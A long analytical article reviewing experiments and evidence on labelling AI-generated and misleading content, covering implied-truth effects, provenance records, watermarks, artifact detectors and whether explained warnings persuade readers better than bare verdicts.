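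Coverage of 33 percent is above all of these thresholds, though only barely above the one for sharing. In the searches on sensitive topics, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 20 to 50 percent of AI-generated content and deepfakes carried labels, depending on the platform, but they had few posts from each. An earlier test they cite found that Instagram automatically labelled only 14 percent of uploaded AI content. At that rate, even the German figures would imply a slight rise in average belief in fakes.

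These thresholds are rough, because they assume the spillover stays the same size as coverage falls. The spillover should shrink under Bayes' rule, since a missing label means less when the platform catches few fakes. But readers could adjust for this only if they knew coverage was low, and platforms don't display the figure. Neither Pennycook and colleagues nor Pawelczyk and colleagues varied coverage within an experiment, so it isn't clear whether readers adjust. It is also unclear whether AI labels increase the sharing of missed fakes, because the German experiment did not ask about sharing. If they do, little would offset the increase, since the "AI-Generated" label barely reduced willingness to share in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues.

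### Marking genuine content as well

The "TRUE" stamps suggest a remedy for AI labels, which is to mark human-made content too. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing labels such as "Human-made" for this reason. The formula shows what such labels would have to achieve. If the platform marks a share *b* of authentic posts as genuine, a missing label multiplies the odds of authenticity by

(1 − b) / (1 − c)

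When *b* equals *c*, the fraction is 1 and a missing label carries no information. Pennycook and colleagues created this balance by stamping three quarters of both the true and the false headlines. A platform that labels a third of its fakes would have to certify a third of its authentic posts to achieve the same balance. If it certified only 1 percent, a missing label would still multiply the odds by 1.48, compared with 1.5 without any certificates. If certificates became more common than labels on fakes, the fraction would fall below 1, and a genuine photograph without a certificate would look suspicious.

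A wrong certificate would also do more damage than a missing label. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-generated faces. The faces had no label, "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". The measured brain responses varied with the labels but did not differ between real and generated faces. The researchers conclude that viewers have little basis for rejecting an inaccurate label, and they also argue for labelling human-made content. They did not measure whether the "Made by a human" label changed belief in unlabelled faces, so the best evidence for this remedy still comes from studies of headlines.

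### Whether reasons would shrink or enlarge the effect

If a flag gives a reason, readers of unlabelled posts learn something about how the system works. By the formula, this affects their belief in those posts to the extent that it changes what share of fakes they think the system catches. Suppose a reader expects half of all posts to be fakes. If they think the system catches 20 percent of the fakes, an unlabelled post has a 56 percent chance of being authentic. If they think it catches 80 percent, the chance is 83 percent.

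Different reasons could push that estimate in opposite directions. If a flag explains that the file contains a provenance record from an AI generator, a careful reader could work out that a fake without such a record would get no label, and so put less weight on a missing label. A note about Tyson's missing tattoo might lead readers to put more weight on a missing label, because it suggests that the system examines every picture closely. Since reasons appear only on flagged posts, a reader looking at an unlabelled picture still can't tell whether the system checked it and found nothing or never checked it.

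The second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues offers some evidence on system-level explanations. Before it began, participants read how fact-checking works and learned that fact-checkers had examined 75 percent of the headlines. The group that saw only "FALSE" stamps also learned that a headline without a stamp was either unchecked or found to be true. Explaining the policy did not remove the implied truth effect.

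But that explanation described a thorough system, which gave participants good reason to trust unstamped headlines. If fact-checkers had examined three quarters of the true headlines, 12 of the 20 unstamped ones had passed a check. The 38.3 percent of participants who thought unstamped headlines had been verified were therefore right about most of them. That share was well above the 21.5 percent in the first experiment, whose instructions did not describe the checking. This fits the idea that a thorough-looking system enlarges the effect, although the more conspicuous stamps could also explain the increase.

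*People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, in which participants relied on warning labels when deciding which news to trust, even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo argue that people have learned to do this because the labels they usually see come from humans and are mostly correct. If so, reasons that make an automated system resemble a careful human checker might lead people to trust it as much, and to draw stronger conclusions when it doesn't flag a post.

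An explanation could instead stress what the system misses. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on refining behavioural experiments with simulations, describes a test of this idea. Respondents imagine a platform that automatically labels AI-generated content, and half of them also learn that the system can miss AI content and mislabel human work. Everyone then judges the same four posts on measures that include AI origin, accuracy and willingness to share. The warning covers errors in general and does not give reasons for particular flags.

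None of these experiments tested whether adding item-level reasons to labels changes belief in unlabelled posts. Pawelczyk and colleagues list explanations for image labels as a subject for future research. Such a study would have to report results for unlabelled fakes and unlabelled authentic images separately, because a rise in belief is harmful for fakes but welcome for authentic images. It would also need roughly nine times as much data as the German experiment to have a good chance of confirming a difference as small as the one estimated there.

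## What evidence a flag can cite, and how strong it is

Experiments on labels measure how much readers change their minds, but the right amount depends on the evidence behind the flag. A detector's verdict can be weaker evidence than it sounds.

Suppose 2 percent of posts on a platform are synthetic, and the platform's detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of authentic posts. Out of 100,000 posts, the detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 synthetic ones and 1,960 of the 98,000 authentic ones. Only 1,800 of the 3,760 flags, or about 48 percent, are correct. Authentic posts outnumber synthetic ones by 49 to 1, so even a 2 percent error rate on authentic posts produces more false flags than true ones.

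The strength of a piece of evidence is how much likelier it is to turn up if the content is synthetic than if it is authentic:

strength = P(evidence | synthetic) / P(evidence | authentic)

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is for a synthetic post than for a real one. Multiplying the odds that a post is synthetic by this ratio gives the new odds. The detector's flag has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.02, or 45, which turns odds of 1 to 49 into 45 to 49. If the flag also cites an independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 20, the odds become 900 to 49, and the chance that the post is synthetic rises to about 95 percent.

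A bare label reads the same in both cases.

The second piece of evidence has to be independent of the first, though. If the detector flagged a picture because of a garbled shop sign, citing the sign afterwards counts the same evidence twice. Partial overlap also weakens the evidence. Suppose a defect appears in 60 percent of synthetic posts and 3 percent of authentic ones, which gives it a strength of 20. If it also appears in 30 percent of the authentic posts that the detector wrongly flags, its strength among flagged posts is only 2, and a flag that cites it is right about 65 percent of the time.

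Strength also depends on the claim. The same evidence can be nearly conclusive for a process label and almost worthless for a harm label.

### Provenance records

A provenance record in the C2PA format contains statements about a file, such as "created" or "edited", and a digital signature. The signer produces the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. A certificate links that public key to a company or device. Software that follows C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, checks a record in roughly this order:

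1. It finds the most recent record in the file and checks the signature against the signer's certificate. It also checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list.
2. It reads the time-stamp, if there is one, to confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and checks that the issuer had not revoked it.
3. It checks the individual statements, along with the records of any earlier files that went into this one.
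4. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and compares it with the hash in the record. If anyone has altered the contents since signing, the two will not match.

A signed record that passes verification shows that a particular signer made the statements in it about this exact file. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that this doesn't show the statements are true, so a reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer. A record in which an AI company states that its model generated the picture is very strong evidence of origin, because an authentic photograph would rarely carry such a record.

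Some labels rest on much weaker data. Image files can also carry unsigned descriptive fields, in formats such as IPTC, that anyone can edit. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and Meta read IPTC fields to label AI images. Someone could therefore add an AI marker to a real photograph. A flag could tell readers which kind of evidence it rests on by citing "a signed record from the generator" or "an unsigned field in the file".

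Signed records can also mislead. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, argues that a conventional camera working offline can't provide high-confidence records unless its hardware includes a secure enclave, a protected area for keys and signing. Even an accurate record can create a false impression. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes one of the report's scenarios, in which an attacker makes a small AI edit to a genuine photograph and attaches a record that correctly mentions AI. The attacker can then use the record to cast doubt on the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the image was edited and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. A reader could then see that AI had changed only a patch of sky, for example.

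A missing record is weak evidence. Many devices and programs never create one, and social media platforms often remove or break records when they resize or compress an upload. In a made-up example, 90 percent of synthetic posts and 97 percent of authentic ones reach readers without a record. A missing record then has a strength of 0.93 and lowers the chance that a post is synthetic from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. If most cameras signed their pictures and platforms preserved the records, a missing one would be evidence that a photograph is synthetic. But authentic pictures from older cameras would also lack records, and Young and colleagues warn that people may come to discredit such pictures.

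### Watermarks

A watermark decoder looks for a pattern that the generator hid in the content. It uses a statistical test, because compression can damage a real watermark and an unmarked file can contain a similar pattern by chance.

In a simplified version, the watermark is a secret sequence of 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The decoder reads 32 bits from the file and counts how many match. If the file has no watermark, each bit has a 50 percent chance of matching, as in a coin toss. For a sequence of *n* bits and a rule that requires at least *t* matches, the false-positive rate is

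[C(*n*, *t*) + C(*n*, *t* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of *n*. The choice of *t* makes an enormous difference:

| Matches required out of 32 | Unmarked files that pass by chance |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 28 | 1 in 104,000 |
| 24 | 1 in 286 |

Requiring fewer matching bits catches more watermarks that compression has damaged, but it also flags more unmarked files. Checking for several generators' watermarks also raises the chance of a false match. With the 28-match rule and 50 different secret sequences, about one unmarked file in 2,000 would match at least one sequence. These figures assume that unmarked files produce random bits, so an operator would have to confirm the rate on a large set of real unmarked files.

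Text watermarks can work in a similar way. At each step the generator uses a secret key to select half of its vocabulary as favoured words, then picks those words more often than chance would. About one in 75,000 unmarked 200-word passages would contain at least 130 favoured words by chance. For 40-word passages, about one in 25 would reach the same proportion (26 favoured words). Young and colleagues note that detection works less well on short texts, and this is one reason why.

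A watermark can be far stronger evidence than a detector's score. If the decoder finds one in 40 percent of synthetic posts and, by chance, in one authentic post in 104,000, its strength is over 40,000. On the platform where 2 percent of posts are synthetic, a watermark alone raises the chance that a post is synthetic to 99.9 percent. In practice, forgery may be a bigger problem than chance. If attackers had planted a watermark on one authentic post in 10,000, the strength would fall below 4,000. That is still ample for most purposes, but the photographers whose pictures the attackers chose would be wrongly flagged.

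Attackers can also remove watermarks. Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed them almost perfectly from images with little loss of quality, and paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark. Many generators don't add watermarks, and a decoder detects only the kinds it was built for. A missing watermark is therefore nearly as uninformative as a missing provenance record.

Even a correctly detected watermark may not give readers the information they care about. Masnick objected on the technology blog Techdirt in August 2026 that Anthropic's watermark for AI-generated text marks a non-native speaker's use of the tool the same way it marks deceptive use.

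A watermark can carry a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the provenance record, so the record can still be found after a platform strips it from the file. The Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints (codes for finding similar images in a database). Only 20 reached what they call high confidence, according to The Decoder. Those 20 had either a valid record that matched the file or a watermark that led to such a record. Young and colleagues suggest that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists. That would spare readers much confusion, but most files have neither signal, so flags on them would have to cite other evidence or give no reason.

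### Visible defects and statistical traces

Artifacts don't depend on a generator's cooperation. They range from defects that anyone can see to patterns that only software can measure.

*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2026) introduces X-AIGD, a benchmark of visible defects in AI-generated images. Twelve trained annotators outlined 18,202 defects in more than 3,000 images from 13 generators and sorted them into seven categories. More than half were distorted edges or shapes, and 11 percent were malformed symbols such as garbled letters. Only 4 percent were violations of common sense or physics, such as an impossible reflection. Such violations are perhaps the easiest defects to explain in a sentence, but because they are rare, a flag will often have to cite something less striking.

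People don't always agree on where the defects are. Xiao and colleagues considered some variation unavoidable because noticing an artifact is partly subjective, so they had three people outline the defects in each image in turn. Each looked at the earlier outlines and added whatever seemed to be missing, even when that conflicted with a previous annotator's interpretation. The researchers kept all the outlines instead of settling the disagreements. Three other people then rated a sample of the defects as clear, ambiguous or absent. Confidence was generally high, but a small proportion of the defects remained controversial.

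This procedure is good for finding as many defects as possible, but each annotator saw the previous outlines, so it can't show how often people would independently mark the same ones. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) more directly compares rating images with marking their defects. When annotators rated images from 1 to 5 for realism and absence of artifacts, their scores differed sharply on 62.2 percent of the images. When they painted over the defective regions instead, the rate of extreme disagreement fell to zero. Some of that drop may come from measuring disagreement differently, but the result still suggests that "the left hand has six fingers" is more dependable than "this looks artificial".

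A defect's strength as evidence is the ratio of how often it appears in generated images to how often it appears in authentic photographs, so agreement that the defect exists isn't enough to establish it. The X-AIGD annotators marked only generated images, so the benchmark can't supply the rate for photographs. That rate matters because people and models can find apparent defects in almost anything. Xiao and colleagues also tested LEGION, a model that outlines and describes artifacts, and it reported at least one in every image, including the real ones. A report that appears for every image has a strength of exactly 1, and a reader should ignore it. A cited defect can count as evidence even if the detector's score didn't depend on it, provided it is rarer in real photographs than in generated images.

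Statistical traces can be more specific. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* (2025), a review of explainable deepfake detection, describes one left by cameras. Tiny manufacturing differences make some pixels on a sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others, which leaves a faint noise pattern in every photograph the camera takes. An investigator can estimate the pattern by averaging the noise in several of the camera's pictures and then look for it in a disputed one. If the pattern is present everywhere except on one face, somebody has probably replaced the face. A fully generated image has no such pattern, but a missing pattern is only weak evidence that an image was generated, because compression and resizing can erase it from real photographs.

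Other traces come from generators. Many early models enlarged a small internal image in steps, using an operation that left regular patterns in the picture. These patterns are usually invisible to the eye, but they stand out when software breaks the image into its spatial frequencies. Newer models may avoid this operation, so their images may lack the patterns a detector was trained to find.

Developers can also use detectors of visible defects, such as bad hands, to improve generators. They can filter training data or reward a generator for cleaner pictures, as *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) explains. The strongest existing detectors learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled images, and developers may have to repeat that work as generators change. *ArtifactLens* needs only a few hundred examples for each type of defect, so detectors may now be able to catch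 up faster.

Generated images in the benchmarks still have visible defects. In X-AIGD, images from every generator averaged at least four marked defects, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024). But the researchers excluded images that annotators considered low-quality or unrealistic, which may have hidden some of the improvement between older and newer generators. All of these generators are also old by late-2026 standards. Someone trying to deceive people can also generate dozens of pictures and post only the cleanest. The absence of visible defects is therefore poor evidence that an image is authentic, even if most generated images still have some.

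There is clearer evidence that existing detectors struggle with images they weren't trained on. Xiao and colleagues tested seven on X-AIGD, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on real and on fake images) ranged from 48.6 to 82.5 percent. The results for four of them imply the following strengths:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Strength | Chance that a flag is right if 2% of posts are synthetic |
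|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDE | 57.2% | 4.2% | 14 | 22% |
| DRCT-ConvB | 74.8% | 9.8% | 8 | 13% |
| Gram-Net | 95.0% | 69.6% | 1.4 | 3% |
| CNNSpot | 5.6% | 8.4% | 0.7 | 1% |

CoDE and DRCT-ConvB date from 2024, and the other two from 2020. None has a strength near the 45 in the opening example. CNNSpot flagged real images more often than fake ones, so its flag was slight evidence that a picture was authentic. Platforms presumably use newer detectors and choose their thresholds more carefully, but they don't publish the rates needed to add them to this table.

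### Outside context

To find out whether a post is true, a checker usually has to look beyond the file, for example by searching for the original photograph, an earlier posting or a report that contradicts the claim.

An original photograph can reveal an edit because a reader can compare the two versions, but the checker must still establish which came first. An earlier posting can rule out a caption, because a picture that was online on Wednesday can't show an event from Friday. The Quint found that the Tyson picture was online before the fight, which is close to conclusive evidence against the caption if the date on the earlier post is reliable.

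A contradictory report is only as reliable as its source, and ten websites repeating one agency story count as one piece of evidence. A lack of other pictures can also be evidence, but its strength depends on how thoroughly the event was covered. Photographers took so many pictures of the Tyson fight that a flag physically present in the ring would almost certainly have appeared in others. Missing pictures are much weaker evidence for a flood in a remote village, or for any event in its first hour, when false posts can already be spreading.

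Outside context can also make a detail in a picture significant. *MIC* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated images paired with claims about real events, distinguishes these images from authentic photographs of other events, which conflict with the claim as a whole. A generated picture may match the event in general but get one element wrong, as when Tyson's tattoo is missing.

Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, compared outside evidence with the verdicts of detectors that examine only pixels. They used two collections of images paired with text, MMFakeBench and DGM4, and tested five detectors on their own. They also built an automated fact-checker around a language model that can search the web, analyse the image and check names and dates. Once it has gathered evidence, one AI agent argues that the claim is false, another defends it, and a third model decides. A second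 version added a detector's verdict and confidence score to the evidence.

They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of a system's flags are correct with how many of the items it should flag it catches:

| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector alone | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fact-checker with a detector's verdict | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fact-checker without it | 0.81 | 0.55 |

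Adding the detector made the fact-checker worse on both collections. Most of the false items in MMFakeBench involve distorted text or images taken from another context, and only a minority contain manipulation a detector could find. The detector therefore classified many of the images as real, often correctly, and the fact-checker counted this as support for the claim.

The detector could also be wrong about the image itself. In one DGM4 example, someone had swapped a face so smoothly that the detector confidently called the picture real. The fact-checker then stopped examining the image early and found the accompanying text factually correct. Both arguing agents cited the detector's verdict, and the final model accepted the item as real.

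Detectors may still have value for checking claims despite these results. The fact-checker lost accuracy because it gave the verdict too much weight, a mistake human readers could also make. Someone who knew a verdict's true strength could give it little weight, and would do no worse on average for having seen it. In another example, a detector's confident verdict on an obviously synthetic image helped the system reach the right answer.

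The advantage of outside evidence is also less certain than the first column suggests. Sagar and colleagues did not test the fact-checker without its search tools, so some of its lead over the detectors may come from what the language model already knew. On DGM4, which includes many subtle face edits, even the better version was right only 55 percent of the time. Web searches can confirm that an event took place without revealing that someone changed a face in the photograph. A checker needs the original picture or a capable detector to find the edit.

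## Whether explained warnings work better on readers

Strong evidence behind a flag helps readers only if they understand it and change their minds. The simplest way to study this is to measure how much a reason adds to a correct verdict. A clean test would show some people the verdict alone and others the same verdict with a reason specific to the item. Few experiments do this. Some explain how the system works in general, and others have no verdict-only group. Most also test warnings that content is false or misleading, so their results apply more to harm labels than to process labels.

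### Explaining how the system works

In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) tested a system-level explanation. They showed 1,473 Americans 20 headlines formatted as social media posts, half of them false, and asked how likely they were to share each one on a scale from 1 to 6. One group saw no warnings. A second saw warnings on all the false headlines and none of the true ones, attributed to a hypothetical system that combined AI with ratings by ordinary people. A third saw the same warnings with a description of how the system had produced them, in the same words every time.

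Without labels, people were 0.267 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The plain label widened that gap by 0.135 points and the explained label widened it by 0.217, and both effects were statistically clear. The explanation added 0.082 points, about 60 percent of the plain label's effect. But the researchers' model gave an 11 percent probability that the explained label was no better than the plain one.

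The coefficients also suggest that any extra benefit from the explanation came mostly from making people readier to share headlines that had no label. Assuming the usual coding, with false headlines as 0 and true ones as 1, both labels lowered willingness to share false headlines by nearly the same amount, 0.155 points for the plain label and 0.161 for the explained one. Willingness to share true headlines fell by 0.020 with the plain label and rose by 0.056 with the explained one. That is useful when a system labels every false headline, but on a real platform people might also become readier to share the false headlines it misses.

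The comparison was also narrow, because people in the plain-label group had read a statement about how the system worked before they began. The experiment therefore measured the effect of repeating an explanation on every label. Many participants also misremembered what they had seen, and those in the plain-label group were more likely to report seeing labels with explanations than labels without them.

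### Scoring the item

*Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings that came closer to giving reasons specific to each headline. Across three experiments, 2,692 Americans each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines about Covid-19, half of them false, on a seven-point scale. Every false headline carried a warning that an AI system disputed it. Some participants also saw a bar chart under the warning, showing scores from 1 to 5 for the headline's content, source and user comments.

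In the first experiment, the bars were blue and showed credibility. People who saw the charts rated headlines as less accurate overall than people who saw only the warning (4.47 against 4.67), but the drop was significant only for the true headlines, which carried neither a warning nor a chart. This is the reverse of the implied truth effect. Seo and colleagues think the charts taught people what to look for, and that people then judged the unflagged headlines the same way and suspected the system of missing some fakes.

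The second experiment added a version of the chart with red bars that showed falsity instead of credibility. False headlines averaged 3.17 with the warning alone, 3.22 with the blue chart and 2.89 with the red one. True headlines averaged 5.48, 5.41 and 5.33, and those differences were not significant. The gap between true and false headlines was 2.31 points with the warning alone and 2.44 with the red chart. That increase is too small to show that the red chart improved discernment.

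The reasons in the red chart probably contributed little to its effect on belief in false headlines. Both charts used the same scores, always two low and one high. Two low scores supported the warning in the blue chart, which rated credibility, but undercut it in the red chart, which rated falsity. People still believed the headlines less with the red chart. They may have been responding to the colour and the word "false". The researchers had also assigned the scores arbitrarily, so Twitter could score 1 as a source under one headline and 5 under another.

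In the third experiment, participants read that the system was "pretty reliable" for half of the headlines and "pretty unreliable" for the other half. Telling them it was reliable raised the average rating of true headlines from 5.35 to 5.68, a larger change than either chart had produced in the second experiment. It lowered ratings of false headlines only among people who saw no chart. Seo and colleagues conclude that a bare warning is enough when readers know the system is reliable, and that a negatively framed explanation can help when a platform cannot reveal how reliable its system is. One weakness is that the user comments under the false headlines already disputed them, so even people who saw only the warning had a reason of sorts to doubt those headlines.

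Written reasons may convey more than a chart. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, used a language model to write explanations for claims about Covid-19 and politics. Some explanations covered the claim's wording, such as emotional language, and others covered its social context, such as who had shared it. People judged claims most accurately when they saw both kinds and the two were consistent. When the two conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. This suggests that readers respond to the content of explanations, at least enough to notice a conflict. But emotional language is weak evidence of falsehood, because true statements can be emotional too. Gong and colleagues' own example of a sentence that such an explanation might flag is one about how the pandemic has "deeply shaken our world".

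### Pointing to the alteration

The obvious way to explain a flag on a doctored photograph is to show what was changed. Ruffin, Wang and Levchenko (2023) tested this in *Explaining Why Fake Photos are Fake*, using altered pictures that had circulated online. They divided 543 Americans into three groups. One saw the original photographs and another saw the altered versions. The third saw the altered versions with the changed area highlighted, the original section beside it and a sentence describing the change. Participants then rated on five-point scales how far they agreed with the message the forger apparently wanted to convey and how they felt about the person pictured.

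The table shows how the answers differed from those of people who saw the altered picture with no explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Altered picture | Agreement with message: original shown | Agreement with message: alteration explained | Feelings towards subject: alteration explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic lawmakers, with swastika patterns added | +0.12 | −0.09 | −0.27* |
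| Donald Trump, with a bloated face | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Joe Biden, with his hands moved to a reporter's breasts | −0.20 | −0.57* | −0.53* |
| Actor Jim Varney, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein added | −0.44* | −0.58* | −0.40* |
| Model Kendall Jenner, with a Black Lives Matter sign and a mask added | −0.50* | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| Gun-control campaigner, tearing the US Constitution instead of a target | −0.62* | −0.44* | +0.01 |
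| Protester hitting a police officer, with an Antifa logo added | −0.19 | −0.25 | +0.13 |

The explanation significantly reduced agreement with the message in three of the seven cases. The altered picture had detectably raised agreement in only three cases, and in two of those the explanation removed most or all of the effect. The exception was the picture of Jenner. Learning that someone had added the sign gives a viewer no reason to think that she opposes Black Lives Matter. Likewise, someone who thinks the lawmakers hold extreme views need not change their mind on learning that the lawmakers' clothes were edited. Ruffin and colleagues did not ask whether people thought the photographs were genuine, which is the belief an explanation should affect most.

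The effect on feelings is more worrying. People who saw the explained picture of Biden agreed less that he touches women inappropriately, yet they felt about half a point worse about him. Ruffin and colleagues suggest that people reason about factual statements but answer questions about feelings more automatically, so the image keeps its influence. The explanation may also convey the smear to viewers who would have missed it. Someone who didn't recognise Jeffrey Epstein beside Varney would have learned from the explanation who he was. This would fit the finding that none of the altered pictures significantly worsened feelings, compared with the originals, when shown without an explanation.

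No group saw the altered pictures with only a verdict, such as "Altered", beneath them. So the experiment can't show whether the explanation worked better than a verdict would have, or whether a verdict would have spared the people pictured.

Ahmed, Busireddy and Dey (2025), in *Enhancing Image Comprehension*, tested which kind of explanation works best, again without a bare label for comparison. Their 90 American participants looked through 45 posts, 15 of which had altered or AI-generated pictures. For a third of the participants, the explanation only described the edit. For a picture of the gun-control campaigner Emma González, it said that someone had replaced a shooting target in her hands with the Constitution. The other participants also learned the purpose of the edit. A "contrastive" explanation said why the forger had chosen that change instead of another, which in González's case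 was to suggest that people who oppose gun violence oppose the Constitution. A "teleological" one put more weight on the forger's goal and the background, such as González's role in organising a national march.

Afterwards, with the posts out of sight, people who had read contrastive explanations correctly recalled the alteration in about 87 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for teleological explanations and 75 percent for plain descriptions. (The counts in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table, but the order is the same.) People who had read about the purpose were also better at saying why someone had altered the picture, which is unsurprising because the plain descriptions gave no motive.

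Ahmed and colleagues also count it as a success that contextual explanations changed fewer opinions about the people and topics shown. Opinions changed in about 14 percent of cases with contrastive explanations and 22 percent with plain descriptions. But a correction should sometimes change opinions. In 81 cases, people changed their view because they had seen the picture before the study and believed it. The evidence for the difference is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports p < 0.001, but the test statistic (7.47, with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.02, and even that assumes the 900 answers from 90 people were independent.

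An explanation of an edit's purpose is also much harder to justify than a description of the edit. Comparing the picture with the original shows that the Constitution replaced a target, but no detector can determine the forger's motive from the pixels. Language models will readily suggest one anyway. In a second study by Ahmed and colleagues, two journalism students preferred explanations written by language models to those written by crowd workers. The students rated clarity, context, motivation and style, and an explanation that confidently gave the wrong motive could score well on all four.

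### Explaining why the claim is wrong

The closest thing to a clean test used X's Community Notes. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 real X posts, half of them misleading. One group saw no fact-checks, and two groups saw a bare flag on every misleading post, attributed either to experts or to the community. A fourth group saw real notes that explained why the posts were misleading. Participants rated how misleading each post was, and the table shows the improvement over the group without fact-checks, in points on a 100-point scale.

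| Fact-check shown | Misleading posts | Unflagged accurate posts | Overall discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Community flag | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Community note | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Notes did more than flags to make people doubt the misleading posts, but flags did more to reassure them about the accurate posts, which carried no mark in any group. Overall discernment averages the two effects, and on that measure notes did not significantly outperform expert flags (p = 0.334).

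The notes were at a disadvantage, however, because they gave reasons without a clear verdict. In a follow-up experiment with 675 people, Drolsbach and colleagues added an explicit "misleading" label to the notes, which improved discernment by a further 1.7 points. Combining the two experiments, they estimate that adding an explanation to the community's verdict improves discernment by 2.5 points, on top of the 5.5 from the flag alone. This gain is worthwhile, and it is the best available estimate of what a reason adds to a verdict. But it comes from comparing groups in separate experiments, so random assignment doesn't rule out other differences between them.

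Notes also raised the credibility of unmarked accurate posts less than expert flags did. If unmarked misleading posts gain as much credibility as unmarked accurate ones, expert flags reduce average belief in misleading posts only when they cover more than 42 percent of them, and notes only when they cover more than 25 percent. This experiment couldn't test that assumption, because every misleading post in the three fact-check groups carried a flag or a note. Still, the smaller effect of notes on unmarked posts fits the first experiment by Seo and colleagues, where explanations made people warier of headlines without a warning.

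Reasons seem to help most when a reader is inclined to believe the falsehood. On posts that suited the reader's own side, a note raised perceived misleadingness more than an expert flag did, by 4.5 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 points among Biden supporters. Neither group showed a significant difference on posts that suited the other side, which they may have dismissed anyway. Mena (2025), in *Reducing Misinformation Credibility*, similarly found in an online experiment that explanations made warning labels more effective against misinformation that seemed highly credible. The explanations also made people more likely to remember which fact-checker was behind the label.

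The notes in these experiments were good, though. Contributors with differing viewpoints had rated each one helpful before X displayed it. The notes also explained why a claim was wrong, which an AI detector can't do by itself.

Evidence from real platforms is less clear. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an analysis of Twitter warnings which found that labels overall did not change interaction with posts, but contextual or well-explained labels could reduce it. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61 percent, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. A more recent study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, does find a reduction. Comparing posts with and without notes measures the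 combined effect of a verdict and its reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons contribute.

### Do reasons persuade better than verdicts?

In surveys, then, a correct flag with a good reason probably persuades people somewhat better than the verdict alone. Concluding that platforms should give reasons requires assuming that people will read them, that the content of the reasons is what persuades them, and that repeating the falsehood won't undo the gain. Supporters of explanations often also assume that reasons work by building trust.

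People read far less in a feed than in a survey. In a separate survey about spotting doctored photographs, Ruffin and colleagues' participants spent an average of 26.6 seconds on each image. Facebook users spend about 1.7 seconds on an item in the mobile feed, according to a company figure that the researchers quote. At four words a second, users could read about seven words in that time. They would need more than five seconds to read the one-sentence description of the González edit, and about half a minute to read one of the explanations that language models wrote for Ahmed and colleagues, which averaged 117 words.

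If one person in ten read the note and everyone else responded only to the verdict, the average gain in discernment would fall from 2.5 points to about a quarter of a point. A note without a verdict would do worse, because people who skipped it would get no warning. A short verdict with the reason directly beneath it avoids that problem and takes hurried readers very little extra time. Hiding the reason behind a tap, as Meta does with "AI info", loses most of the gain.

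It is less clear whether the content of the reasons persuades readers. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, people believed false headlines less when they saw the red charts, even though the scores pointed the wrong way. Epstein and colleagues cite research in which even nonsensical explanations made people more willing to accept a machine's recommendation. They also describe an experiment in which an empty reason worked as well as a real one in persuading people to grant a small request, but did not work for a larger request. Someone deciding whether to share a post has little at stake, so an empty reason might work there too.

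Gong and colleagues found that conflicting explanations did not help, which counts against the view that any explanation helps regardless of what it says. But Community Notes are longer and more detailed than bare flags, as well as giving reasons. Drolsbach and colleagues did not test notes of the same length that said nothing useful, so part of the notes' advantage could come from looking well researched. If so, a platform could get much of the benefit from text that only sounds like a reason.

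There is less evidence that reasons work by building trust. In the experiment by Epstein and colleagues, explanations did not raise trust in the labels. In all three experiments by Seo and colleagues, people trusted the AI system most when it gave no explanation, for example 5.51 against 5.23 on a seven-point scale in the first. People did trust Community Notes more than flags, rating them 0.63 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for expert flags and 0.57 for community flags. Drolsbach and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the explanations, not to who wrote them, because the two kinds of flag scored so similarly.

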